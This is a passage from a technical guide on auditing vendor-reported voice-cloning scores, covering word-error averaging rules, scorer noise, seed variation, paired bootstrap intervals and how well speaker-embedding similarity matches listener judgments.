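Averaging by clip gives every recording the same weight, while pooling weights each recording by its word count. The results agree if all the texts are equally long. They differ most when short texts have unusually high error rates, as in this example.

Pooling errors across clips and averaging the error rates of individual clips are both in use. PatientDesk pools the errors in its public Turkish results. MeetEval, a toolkit for scoring transcripts of meetings, also pools errors, and its documentation warns that the combined rate is not the average of the separate rates. Zhu and Kang's script prints the clip average as "Seed-TTS WER" and the pooled rate as "WER". Since they wrote the script to follow ByteDance's, the labels are good evidence that the Seed-TTS protocol averages by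 clip. An auditor should compare a reported Seed-TTS Eval score with the clip average unless the vendor states another rule.

The clip average is sensitive to rare breakdowns. If a model gets stuck and adds 50 extra words to a five-word sentence, that clip has an error rate of 1,000% and alone raises the average over 1,088 clips by 0.92 percentage points. If the texts averaged ten words, the same 50 errors would raise the pooled rate by only about 0.46 points. When good systems score between 1% and 2%, one missing or replaced file could change a model's place in the ranking.

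If the vendor doesn't state its rule, the auditor can calculate both figures and check whether either matches the reported score. But this gives the vendor two chances to match, so the auditor should publish both results, not just the one that fits.

### ClonEval as a second scoring tool

*ClonEval*, by Christop and colleagues, simplifies the procedure by measuring only similarity and not word errors. The auditor puts the reference clips in one folder and the clones in another, with identical file names for each pair, and runs a single command. The library resamples the audio to 16 kHz and computes a WavLM similarity for each pair. It writes one file with the results for every pair and another with the averages.

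The *ClonEval* benchmark also specifies the data, which comes mainly from the "test-clean" part of LibriSpeech, along with four collections of emotional speech by English speakers. For each reference clip, the protocol randomly picks a target text from the other sentences in the same collection. A vendor that runs the benchmark twice could therefore get different texts, but this doesn't affect recomputation, which starts from finished recordings.

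The defaults make scores easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more representative. One emotional collection, RAVDESS, contains only two sentences, so the target text is always the sentence not in the reference clip. Another, TESS, has only two speakers. The overall score still weights all five collections equally. XTTS-v2, the best system in the tests by Christop and colleagues, averaged 0.8881, 0.8060, 0.8539, 0.8135 and 0.8167 on the five collections, and the unweighted mean of these figures is the reported 0.8356. An auditor who averaged all the clips together instead would probably get a different number.

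The default WavLM model is unclear, because the description of the evaluation procedure names a base-sized model while the library's instructions require WavLM-Large. An auditor would need to know which one the vendor loaded. If the vendor can't say, scoring the recordings with both would at least show whether either gives the reported number.

*ClonEval* doesn't check the words, so a system that returned the reference clip unchanged would get a perfect similarity score. It would also score 1 on the other features the library compares, such as pitch and loudness. The library wouldn't detect a clone that had the right voice but spoke nonsense. An auditor who has the target texts should add a word-error test, such as the one from the Seed-TTS protocol.

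The library can score released samples without the model, but the instructions for ClonEval's *Open Voice Cloning Leaderboard* include no way to submit recordings alone. Developers email a link to their model, which joins the public ranking after an evaluation. A vendor that withholds its model can still publish its clones and the library's output files, but only outside the leaderboard.

### Comparing the result with the report

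Consider an invented vendor that reports an average similarity of 0.68 and releases four clips. The auditor finds similarities of 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 and 0.56:

(0.71 + 0.64 + 0.69 + 0.56) / 4 = 0.65.

The result is 0.03 below the report. Leaving out the worst clip removes the gap:

(0.71 + 0.64 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.68.

So the difference could come from omitting the fourth recording. The vendor's script may have failed to find the file and averaged the other three, or the vendor may have left it out on purpose.

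The vendor may instead have averaged all four clips but got a different score for the fourth. If the first three scores are right, the fourth must have scored about 0.68 in the vendor's test, because 4 × 0.68 − 2.04 = 0.68. Allowing for rounding in the reported average, it could have been anywhere from 0.66 to 0.70. Perhaps the vendor compared that clone with a different reference clip, or released a different version of the recording from the one it scored. The average alone isn't enough to tell whether the vendor omitted the fourth clip or scored it differently, but a per-clip record from the vendor would settle this, since the fourth score would be either missing or different from the recomputed one.

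Omitting one clip from a full test would hardly change the average similarity. To raise the average from 0.65 to 0.68, a vendor would have to drop 272 of 1,088 recordings, a quarter of the set, if the dropped clips averaged 0.56. If they were complete failures averaging 0.10, dropping about 56 would be enough. An auditor can use this calculation to judge whether a few lost files could plausibly explain the difference between the reported and recomputed scores or whether something larger went wrong.

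Averages can match even when individual scores don't, since one clip scoring 0.05 too high cancels out another scoring 0.05 too low. If the vendor published per-clip scores, the auditor should compare them one by one. Very small differences are normal even with the right files. According to a comment in *eval seedtts testset*, Paraformer's results change slightly with the number of graphics processors, because that changes how many recordings the program handles at once. Larger differences on a few clips are usually worth investigating, including by listening to those clips.

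If the files are complete and correctly paired, and both the averages and the individual scores match, the auditor has confirmed the narrow but useful claim that the published recordings, scored in the stated way, give the reported score.

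## How closely should the recomputed score match the reported one?

An auditor who rescores the vendor's recordings with the same tool and settings should get a word error rate within about 0.01 percentage points of the reported one on a test of 12,000 words. Honestly reported scores often differ by much more, because a small change in the method can move the rate by 0.1 points, and a different choice of test sentences can move it by more than one point. Knowing the usual size of each effect helps an auditor decide whether a gap needs an explanation.

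### Rounding inside the recognizer

Recomputing a word error rate from stored transcripts is only arithmetic, so PatientDesk's per-clip records reproduce its reported rates exactly. Running the speech recognizer again can change the result. When Saygili and colleagues re-scored one set of Alania-2 recordings on a different graphics processor (GPU), three of the 1,485 transcripts changed and the word error rate moved by 0.0085 percentage points. The target texts contain 11,751 words, so this is a change of one word error out of about 170.

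The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of additions inside a recognizer can differ between GPUs, or on the same GPU when it processes a different number of recordings at once. The recognizer nearly always outputs the same word, but a tiny rounding difference can change the output when two words have almost equal scores.

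Published reference values also contain this noise. According to a comment in F5-TTS's scoring script, the 1.254% error rate for genuine Mandarin speech seems to come from a run with four parallel workers, and using a different number of workers can change it slightly.

The effect is larger on small tests. One extra error in a ten-word sentence raises the word error rate averaged over 1,088 clips by 0.009 points, but raises the average over 40 clips by 0.25 points. Speaker similarity should be steadier than word error rate, because a tiny rounding difference can change a transcribed word but should change an embedding only slightly. PatientDesk's check covered only transcripts, though, so an auditor should measure the effect on similarity directly.

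The vendor's own rounding can matter more than the hardware. A reported 1.1% could stand for anything from 1.05% to 1.15%.

### Rebuilding a protocol

Larger differences arise when someone writes the scoring code again. Keon Lee, the first author of the paper on the cloning model DiTTo-TTS, did this for that paper's evaluation and published the result as *evaluate-zero-shot-tts*. The package covers two tasks on LibriSpeech. In the continuation task, the model hears the first three seconds of a recording and continues it. In the cross-sentence task, it hears a clip from another recording by the same speaker. Lee lists published scores beside reproduced ones, including scores for an unofficial copy of VALL-E:

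| Recordings | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | SIM | 0.754 | 0.7395 |
| Genuine speech | WER | 2.2% | 2.15% |
| YourTTS, continuation | WER | 7.57% | 7.70% |
| YourTTS, cross-sentence | WER | 7.92% | 7.85% |
| YourTTS, cross-sentence | SIM | 0.3755 | 0.3728 |
| VALL-E copy, continuation | WER | 3.81% | 3.79% |
| VALL-E copy, continuation | SIM | 0.2875 | 0.2870 |
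| VALL-E copy, cross-sentence | WER | 7.63% | 7.54% |

The biggest similarity gap, 0.0145, is for genuine speech. Random generation can't explain it, because no model generated those recordings. The gap may arise because the two scores compare different pairs of recordings. Lee's package compares each recording with another whole recording by the same speaker. The published score, 0.754, originally comes from the VALL-E paper. *Position*, a critique by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) of how researchers evaluate speech synthesis, says that score compares the first three seconds of a recording with the rest of it.

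The gaps for YourTTS and the VALL-E copy are harder to interpret because the package generates new clips with both models, which mixes any difference in scoring with random variation in the speech. YourTTS did slightly worse than published on one task and slightly better on the other, which looks more like chance than a consistent fault in the code.

A short description of a protocol can easily leave out details that matter. In Lee's test set, clips for the cross-sentence task end at a word boundary and last at most three seconds, while those for the continuation task last exactly three seconds. Someone who rebuilt the test by cutting every clip at exactly three seconds would sometimes give the model a cross-sentence clip that ends mid-word.

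### Different sentences and different pairs

The choice of test sentences can change a score far more than any of this. Yang and colleagues tested MaskGCT, an open cloning model, on two subsets of LibriSpeech's "test-clean" recordings that other researchers had used. With the same recognizer, its word error rate was 2.63% on 40 utterances and 4.22% on 1,234. Either figure could accurately be labeled "MaskGCT, LibriSpeech test-clean" in a table. F5-TTS's developers used a third subset, which has 1,127 utterances and includes punctuation and capital letters in the texts.

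The smaller subset may contain easier sentences, or the model may have done better on it by chance. If its texts average 20 words, the 40 utterances contain 800 words, and the gap between the two rates is about 13 word errors. A few garbled clips could account for that.

Sampling error shouldn't affect an audit if the vendor releases every recording behind the score. But if a vendor reports an average over 1,234 clips and releases only 40 of them, the auditor's result could be far from the reported one even though nobody made a mistake. The auditor should then report that the average can't be recomputed from the released samples, not that the scores don't match.

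Similarity scores also depend on which audio the scorer compares. In the continuation task, the model hears three seconds of genuine speech, called the prompt. The scorer can keep or remove the prompt before making the comparison. VALL-E's developers removed it, while those of its successor, VALL-E 2, kept it. Yang and colleagues show that genuine speech scores 0.754 without the prompt and 0.905 with it, presumably because keeping it puts the same audio on both sides of the comparison. The difference of 0.151 is nearly as large as the 0.174 by which genuine speech outscored VALL-E's clones in the original VALL-E test.

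Even a careful description can leave doubt about such a setting. Yang and colleagues say the method with the prompt compares the full output with the entire genuine recording. That would compare genuine speech with itself and give a score of 1. The 0.905 more likely comes from comparing the short prompt with the whole recording, which the scoring script would confirm or rule out.

In PatientDesk's Alania-2 cloning tests, Saygili and colleagues compared each clone with a separate recording of the speaker rather than the reference clip that the model imitated. An auditor who used the reference clip would probably get a higher score, because a clone can copy that clip's background noise and speaking style.

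### When a shared tool drifts

ByteDance published its Seed-TTS scripts so that others could score models the same way, but some developers have since rewritten them for their own software. One port follows the original closely on word errors, using the same recognizers, the same rules for removing punctuation and the same averaging by clip. For similarity, however, it defaults to a general WavLM model instead of the one fine-tuned for speaker verification. The documentation at the top of the code discloses this, and the program prints a warning when it loads the model. Users can choose another model to get closer to the original. But someone who later sees "Seed-TTS SIM" in a table of results can't tell from that label which model produced the number.

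The port's developers don't give the size of the effect, but it could be large. The general model learned from speech without being trained to tell speakers apart, and the port just averages its output over the clip. The unusually high similarity scores on *ClonEval* probably also come from a different version of WavLM.

The port also leaves a clip out of the average word error rate if the recognizer returns an empty transcript, and it prints the number of such clips separately. A tool that counts these clips as errors would give a higher rate for the same recordings.

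Documentation can also disagree with the code. The port's documentation implies that the port measures similarity by default, but the code does so only if the user turns that option on.

A tool's behavior can change even when nobody edits it, because it depends on other software. A newer release of jiwer, a common package for counting word errors, removed a function that older scoring scripts call, so the port includes a replacement. The port also forces Whisper to use 32-bit numbers because newer releases of another package would load it in 16-bit. Lee's package fixes the versions of some dependencies but not of Whisper or the text normalizer, so two people who install the same version of the package a year apart could get different normalization rules.

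Naming the recognizer doesn't fully specify the setup either. PatientDesk used Whisper large-v3 both to filter the training data for Antalia-2 Mini, tracking one candidate transcript at a time, and to score the benchmark, tracking five. A vendor should therefore publish the full list of installed packages and the command it ran. If the vendor also reports its own score for the genuine recordings, an auditor can detect much of this drift by scoring those recordings first.

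### Variation between runs of the model

Scoring the same recordings again reveals only the noise in the scorer. Regeneration adds the variation between runs of the model, which PatientDesk measured for Antalia-2 Mini. Saygili and colleagues generated the 495 benchmark sentences with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the three word error rates was about 0.13 points. That is roughly 15 times the change from switching GPUs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but it is enough for a useful calculation. The average of three runs would have a standard deviation of

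0.13 / √3 ≈ 0.075 points,

and the difference between two such averages would have one of

0.075 × √2 ≈ 0.11 points.

Two honest testers who each ran the model three times could therefore easily differ by 0.1 points and occasionally by 0.2. PatientDesk's results fit this. Version 1.0.1 of Antalia-2 Mini scored 1.09% with one set of three seeds and 1.02% with another.

Similarity scores for clones also vary. In PatientDesk's four-speaker cloning test, instant clones averaged 0.651 with the reference software, 0.659 with the company's own serving software, and 0.676 when the serving software generated several voices together. With only four speakers, the increase to 0.676 could easily be chance. An auditor who regenerates clones through an API shouldn't expect the scores to match to the third decimal place.

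Some of the variation comes from processing that the auditor might not notice. If a customer uploads a long recording, PatientDesk's service automatically picks the cleanest 20 seconds as the reference. In the company's test, this gave an average similarity of 0.672, compared with 0.637 for the first 20 seconds. An auditor who cut the recording by hand could get a score 0.035 lower just from using a different reference clip.

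Using the same seed helps, but it guarantees identical audio only with the same software. In one check with the same seed, the browser version of Antalia-2 Mini produced slightly different audio from the Python version, but Whisper transcribed all 50 test sentences identically. A new seed changed two of the 50 transcripts.

### The paired bootstrap

Scores also depend on which sentences happen to be in the test. Testers can estimate this effect without generating new speech by drawing repeatedly from the sentences they already have, a method called the bootstrap. When they use it to compare two systems on the same sentences, it is called a paired bootstrap.

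Suppose two systems each read four ten-word sentences. System A makes 2, 0, 1 and 0 errors, and System B makes 2, 0, 0 and 0. A's word error rate is 2.5 points higher, since it made one more error in 40 words. The tester now draws four sentences at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the two systems' results for each sentence together:

| Sentences drawn | A's errors | B's errors | Difference in WER |
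|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3, 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 points |

The advantage of pairing is that drawing the first sentence twice doesn't change the difference between the systems, because that sentence is hard for both. After thousands of draws, the tester discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences, which leaves a 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show which system is better.

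Saygili and colleagues used at least 10,000 draws of the 495 sentences for each comparison. These are some of their results for Antalia-2 Mini:

| Comparison | Difference in WER | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0.1 minus EMA Lightning, public test code | +0.05 points | −0.22 to +0.32 |
| Version 1.0.1 minus EMA Lightning, private test code | +0.02 points | −0.25 to +0.27 |
| Version 1.0.1 minus VoxCPM2, the model that generated its training speech | +0.10 points | −0.25 to +0.45 |
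| Version 1.0.0 minus an earlier pre-release version | −0.33 points | −0.56 to −0.12 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and part of that improvement may come from tuning on the same sentences. 495 sentences, read three times each, are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.27 points, so the first two intervals don't prove that Antalia-2 Mini and EMA Lightning are equally good.

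An interval can still be too narrow if it accounts only for the choice of sentences. Antalia-2 Mini seemed better than an early voice of Alania-2 on one of two error rates, because the interval for that difference excluded zero. When Saygili and colleagues drew at random from the three readings of each sentence as well as from the sentences, both intervals included zero. They had only one VoxCPM2 reading of each sentence, so its interval leaves out variation between seeds.

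An outsider can do this analysis for any two systems in PatientDesk's public per-clip records, although they would have to write the bootstrap script. A published average isn't enough for this. EMA Lightning's developer reports 1.43% for the commercial system ElevenLabs v4, 0.34 points above Antalia-2 Mini, but nobody can calculate a paired interval for that gap without the results for each sentence.

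These intervals are useful for comparing systems, but they are the wrong tolerance for a recomputation. Suppose a vendor reports 1.09% and the auditor gets 1.29% from the same recordings. The 0.20-point gap is smaller than 0.27, but it is about 24 word errors in 11,751 words, whereas changing the GPU changed PatientDesk's count by one. Both calculations use the same sentences and recordings, so differences in the test material cannot explain the gap.

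A gap of 0.04 in similarity also needs explaining when two people score the same files with the same embedding model. Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, which is sensible advice for comparing voices. They give it because a style instruction alone lowered a voice's similarity to its plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80.

### How to read a mismatch

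The auditor should set a tolerance before comparing any results. One way to do this is to score the released samples twice, changing the GPU or the number of recordings in a batch, and note how far the average moves. The auditor then allows for rounding in the reported score, since a reported 1.09% means a measured value between 1.085% and 1.095%. If re-scoring moves the result by 0.0085 points, anything from about 1.08% to 1.10% counts as a match, and the auditor can attribute the difference to scorer noise.

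For a larger gap, the auditor looks for a documented setting that differs from their own, changes only that setting and scores the recordings again. The setting explains the gap if the new result falls within the tolerance, preferably for each clip as well as on average. For instance, an auditor might get 0.754 for genuine speech where the vendor reports 0.905, and find that the vendor's script keeps the prompt. If keeping the prompt gives the auditor 0.905 too, it explains the gap.

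The setting should be one that the vendor documented, because a long enough search will often find a match by luck. Suppose the auditor tries eight combinations of recognizer, text normalizer and averaging rule. Their results fall independently and at random across a range of 0.4 points, and the auditor accepts anything within 0.01 points of the reported score. Each combination has about a 5% chance of matching, so the chance that at least one does is

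1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

Yang and colleagues ask researchers to publish their dataset splits, prompt lists, task definitions and metric settings, which would greatly reduce this kind of guesswork. They note that most studies don't release their prompt lists.

A documented difference may also be only one of several possible explanations for a mismatch. PatientDesk measured a higher word error rate than EMA Lightning reported. EMA Lightning used a different text normalizer, which could explain the gap, but so could new random seeds, because PatientDesk had to generate the speech again. PatientDesk could have ruled out the seeds if it had had the original recordings.

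A gap that no documented setting explains doesn't prove dishonesty, since the vendor may have uploaded the wrong files or forgotten to record a setting. The auditor should publish the size of the gap, the exact software used and the per-clip results, and ask the vendor for its own per-clip record. The same applies if the recomputed score is better than the reported one, because that also means the files or method differ from what the vendor described.

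## Does a high similarity score mean that people hear the same voice?

A vendor that reports a high similarity score usually wants readers to conclude that its clones sound like the people they imitate. Recomputing the score can't confirm this, because the conclusion depends on how closely distances between speaker embeddings match what listeners hear. Several recent studies have found that the two are related, but only loosely. The relationship is weakest among good clones of the right person, where an auditor needs it most.

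### What listeners hear in clones

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. The recordings feature 100 public figures who speak American English, divided into 20 groups of five. Members of each group share a gender, an age bracket and a broad variety of English, such as Southern or New York City English.

Each person has one fixed reference recording from an interview or podcast, which the researchers paired with 98 other recordings. Some of these are genuine and some are clones from Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system. Most are morphs, which mix the cloned voices of two people from the same group in varying proportions. The listeners gave 124,876 answers on 9,800 pairs:

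| Recording paired with the reference | Pairs | Average share of "same speaker" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 400 | 59% |
| A genuine recording of someone else in the group | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of someone else in the group | 400 | 27% |
| A morph of two people in the group | 8,100 | 38% |

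Listeners judged a clone and its source speaker to be different people in 41% of their answers. They made the same judgment about two real recordings of one person 31% of the time, so the clones did about ten points worse than real speech. Most listeners didn't know the voices. In 78% of the answers, the listener could not correctly name the reference speaker from a short list. Unfamiliar voices are much harder for people to match than familiar ones.

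The test was also stricter than the usual similarity score. Tang and Groh made each clone from a different recording than the one listeners compared it with, so copying the source clip's background noise didn't make a clone a better match.

Individual clones varied widely around the average. For 26% of the clones, most listeners answered "different", and for another 16% the vote was tied. Each clone received only about ten answers, so some of this variation is due to chance.

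### How well similarity scores predict the answers

Tang and Groh then computed the cosine similarity of every pair with eleven public models and correlated it with the share of listeners who answered "same". Six of the models learned to tell labelled speakers apart. Four are self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabelled speech, and the last is the speech recognizer Whisper.

Even an ideal model couldn't predict the shares perfectly, because a different group of listeners would have answered somewhat differently. The researchers estimated the limit by repeatedly splitting the listeners into two random halves and comparing the halves' answers. They concluded that a model could explain at most 70.5% of the variance in the shares. The best model, resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656, so it explained 43% of the variance (0.656²), which is 61% of the estimated maximum.

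The last column below gives each model's equal error rate on genuine recordings. This is the error rate at the threshold where the model wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker.

| Model | Correlation, all pairs | Share of explainable variance | Correlation, clones of the same person | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resemblyzer | 0.656 | 61% | 0.513 | 12.0% |
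| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.646 | 59% | 0.453 | 1.6% |
| TitaNet | 0.638 | 58% | 0.498 | 1.6% |
| WeSpeaker | 0.627 | 56% | 0.407 | 1.5% |
| RawNet3 | 0.617 | 54% | 0.336 | 1.9% |
| x-vector | 0.597 | 51% | 0.451 | 11.1% |
| WavLM (self-supervised) | 0.510 | 37% | 0.413 | 26.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.471 | 31% | 0.360 | 32.0% |
| XLS-R | 0.465 | 31% | 0.414 | 26.4% |
| HuBERT | 0.458 | 30% | 0.366 | 31.1% |
| Whisper | 0.226 | 7% | 0.064 | 37.5% |

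The better models do well when measured by how often they agree with the majority of listeners. Resemblyzer did so on 79% of the pairs, more often than 72% of individual listeners did.

But the figures for all pairs include many easy cases, such as recordings of two clearly different people. A vendor's test contains only clones of the intended speaker, and on pairs of that kind the six speaker models had correlations of 0.34 to 0.51. Listeners' answers were also noisier on these pairs, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.76. Resemblyzer explained about 45% of the explainable variance among these clones, and RawNet3 about 19%.

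A high score is also weaker evidence that people will hear the same voice when the recording is a clone than when it is genuine. For resemblyzer, the reported slopes imply that an extra 0.1 of similarity adds about 25 percentage points to the share of "same" answers for genuine recordings, but only about 19 points for clones and morphs. The increase was smaller for clones and morphs in all eleven models. Anyone who judges clones by the scores of genuine recordings will therefore overestimate how often people hear a high-scoring clone as the same voice.

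All of these clones came from one commercial system. A follow-up with CosyVoice 2, an open system, had only 60 pairs, too few to show whether the effect is general. Tang and Groh also tested only a general WavLM, not the verification-trained version in the Seed-TTS protocol, so the WavLM row is weak evidence about the scorer used for most published similarity figures.

### Accurate verification is a different skill

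Resemblyzer's similarity scores match listeners' judgments better than WeSpeaker's do, even though its error rate in verifying speakers is about eight times as high. The model that verifies speakers more accurately is therefore not always the better judge of likeness, though developers tend to choose embedding models on that assumption.

*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. The scores came from five kinds of embedding model, each trained with seven different objectives. Across the 35 combinations, the correlation between a model's error rate and its agreement with listeners was only 0.07.

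The training objective mattered far more. One common objective, AAM-Softmax, forces a fixed margin between speakers. An ECAPA-TDNN model trained this way had a correlation of 0.11 with the ratings. The same model reached 0.41 with an objective that compares each recording with other recordings of the same speaker, although both versions had an error rate of 1.47%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of independent directions along which a model spreads speakers. Many directions help a model tell thousands of people apart, but listeners seem to judge voices along only a few. When the researchers cut one model's embedding from 192 numbers to three, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its error rate also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%. A low error rate is therefore a weak reason to trust a model's similarity scores as a measure of how alike voices sound. The ratings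 covered only genuine recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that the three-number version would be the best one for scoring clones.

Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, found that 43 general speech models matched listeners' ratings only partly, and that the match depended on which layer of the network supplied the embedding.

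### Background noise, short clips and scores near the top

An embedding contains more than the voice. Yang and colleagues note that similarity scores can shift with the recording channel, the background noise and the sounds being spoken. A model can therefore raise its score by copying the recording conditions as well as the voice.

In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared their own model with rivals on 674 samples from 30 speakers. They say that their model imitates the reference clip "including its acoustic quirks". They scored each clone against that clip and against the average embedding of four clips of the speaker. With ECAPA-TDNN, their model's lead over Qwen3-TTS 1.7B was 0.092 against the single clip and 0.061 against the average. With a verification version of WavLM, it led by 0.006 against the single clip, but both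 models scored 0.951 against the average. Some of the advantage apparently came from similarity to one recording. The average doesn't remove this effect completely, because the reference clip is one of the four.

Clip length also affects the score, because a short clip gives the embedding model less speech to analyze. Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* that genuine recordings of one speaker had an average similarity of 0.917 for long sentences and 0.827 for short ones.

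Similarity scores also stop separating good systems near the top of the range. Seed-TTS clones already score higher than genuine recordings of the same people, so a further increase isn't evidence that a clone is closer to the real voice. Yang and colleagues say that above a certain level, higher similarity brings little improvement that people can hear.

People can still hear differences between voices when the similarity score is high. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) describes a study in which listeners marked the parts of words where the accent of generated speech seemed different. The study's automatic distance measures had only a limited correlation with those marks. A single score for a whole recording can easily miss a difference in one vowel that a listener from the same region would notice immediately.

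### Circular scoring

Scoring is circular when a vendor uses the same embedding network to build a voice model and to grade it. The similarity score can then rise without the clones sounding any more like the speaker.

This can happen through training. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the model generates several versions of each sentence. A recognizer and a speaker-embedding model score every version, and training makes high-scoring speech more likely. *SwanVoice* (2026) describes a similar reward, based half on pronunciation and half on cosine similarity to the reference clip.

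When a reward is the average of the pronunciation and similarity scores, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A recording with 0.9 for pronunciation and 0.6 for similarity gets the same reward, 0.75, as one with 0.7 and 0.8. The training method in *AuK Technical Report* (2026) prevents this by comparing similarity only among versions without word errors, but it doesn't stop a model from exploiting weaknesses in the similarity score itself.

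Those weaknesses exist because an embedding reduces several seconds of audio to a few hundred numbers, so many recordings that sound different have nearly the same embedding. Training that rewards the cosine reinforces any change that increases it, whether or not people can hear it. Word error rate has the same problem as a reward. According to Yang and colleagues, models trained on it tend to produce monotonous speech, since flat speech is easy to transcribe.

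Circularity can also come from the model's input. Some systems receive the target speaker's embedding as a description of the voice to produce. If the network that computed this embedding also scores the output, the test partly measures whether the model can reproduce the embedding. Anything the network doesn't capture, such as a speaker's rhythm, may be missing from both the embedding and the score.

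Using a speaker-embedding model in training is a reasonable way to improve a voice model, and the clones may get better. To show that they do, a vendor needs to compute the published score with a different network. Mikheev and colleagues gave their model embeddings from the Qwen3-TTS speaker encoder and scored it with three other networks. Outsiders can't check which network a vendor used in training when the model is withheld, so the vendor should name it.

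### Voices that embeddings confuse

A clone can also get a high similarity score because many people have similar voices. The July 2026 study *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* examined professional voice actors, a difficult case because they train their voices in similar ways and perform many characters. It used about 63 hours of speech by 1,168 Japanese actors, cut into segments of three to four seconds.

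The task was to name the actor in each segment. The best combination of embedding models misidentified the actor about 2.6% of the time, several times the rate for comparable groups of ordinary speakers. When the test segments came from different recording sessions than the examples of each actor, the best error rate was 13.0%. More sophisticated ways of comparing the embeddings did not remove these errors.

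The study then used a fixed similarity threshold to try to identify whose voice each clone imitated. With a general English embedding model, about half of the clones of people outside the collection matched some actor in it. The same threshold missed 32% of the clones that did imitate an actor in the collection. A higher threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more real ones. An embedding model trained on Japanese voice actors cut the false match rate to between 1.5% and 10%, depending on the test.

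An auditor therefore needs more than a high score against the intended speaker. The clone should also score clearly higher against that speaker than against similar people. The English model's poor results are a reason not to use a scorer on a language or speaking style far from its training data.

Listeners have trouble with acted voices too. The voice-actor study cites an experiment with 798 fans of an online entertainer who performs behind an animated character. When the fans heard that entertainer's voice and someone else's, 56% said both came from the same person, although embedding models separated them easily. Each fan heard only one pair of this kind, so the result is preliminary.

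### Ranking systems is easier than judging clones

Similarity scores look better when the task is to rank whole systems. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, collected more than 11,000 ratings of 20 open cloning systems from 200 listeners. The test covered clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's conversations. For each kind of speech, the researchers compared the listeners' ranking of the systems with the rankings from 16 automatic measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings:

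| Automatic measure | Listeners rated | Clean | Noisy | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 similarity | Speaker similarity | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ECAPA-TDNN similarity | Speaker similarity | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| TTSDS2 | Speaker similarity | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| TTSDS2 | Naturalness | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| UTMOS | Naturalness | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
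| Word error rate | Naturalness | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

Word error rate should have a negative correlation, because lower is better, but the correlation is weak. The correlation for UTMOS disappears outside audiobooks. Ozkose and colleagues found a related problem with another predictor, DNSMOS-Pro, which scored a synthetic Turkish voice at 4.23 and genuine recordings at 3.60. They conclude that such predictors give clean audio higher scores, even when it is less natural.

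TTSDS2 is the researchers' own measure. It compares a whole set of synthetic recordings with a set of genuine ones on features of speaker identity, rhythm and pitch, intelligibility, and speech in general. For each feature, it measures how far the synthetic set lies from genuine speech and from artificial noise:

score = 100 × distance from noise / (distance from genuine speech + distance from noise)

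A set of recordings that is nine times as far from noise as from genuine speech scores 90. The final score averages the features within each of the four groups and then averages the groups. It needs only 50 to 100 recordings, so an auditor could compute it from a small release. Minixhofer and colleagues warn that the score can't replace listening tests and may not detect when a system says the wrong words.

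The similarity models did fairly well here partly because the systems were so different. Listeners' average ratings for speaker similarity ranged from 2.06 to 4.39 out of 5. The top ratings were nearly identical, with MaskGCT at 4.39 and both E2-TTS and genuine speech at 4.37. A score that distinguishes poor systems from good ones may still not help in choosing between two good ones, or in deciding whether a particular clone sounds like its speaker.

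### Scoring the clones with a second model

With the released recordings, the easiest way for an auditor to go beyond the vendor's own score is to run a second embedding model on the same files. It should differ from the vendor's scorer in its training data and objective, because related models share mistakes. In Tang and Groh's data, pairwise correlations between the six speaker models' scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and all six models were trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, so agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than it appears. If the vendor used WavLM, Resemblyzer is a sensible second scorer for English because its scores best matched listeners' judgments.

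Similarity rankings depend on the embedding model, so they can differ even when vendors report honestly. In the test by Mikheev and colleagues, IndexTTS2 ranked second of seven systems under ECAPA-TDNN and fifth under WavLM. A change in rank alone therefore isn't evidence that a vendor tuned its model to the scorer.

When two scorers disagree about a vendor's clones, clones from other systems can help explain why. Suppose the vendor's clones lead by a wide margin under its own scorer but fall to the middle under the second. If several open systems with similar scores fall by as much, the second scorer probably gives lower scores to synthetic speech in general. If only the vendor's clones fall, circular scoring is a serious possibility, and the auditor should ask which embedding network the vendor used in training.

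When similarity scores are inconsistent for only some speakers, that suggests a problem with the models that compute them. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 14 speakers who don't identify as cisgender and 14 from a general collection. For the system Zonos, the first group's clones scored higher than the second's with one embedding model, lower with another, and not significantly differently with a third. Listeners' judgments didn't differ significantly between the groups either. The researchers suspect that the embedding models' training data contains too few voices like those in the first group.

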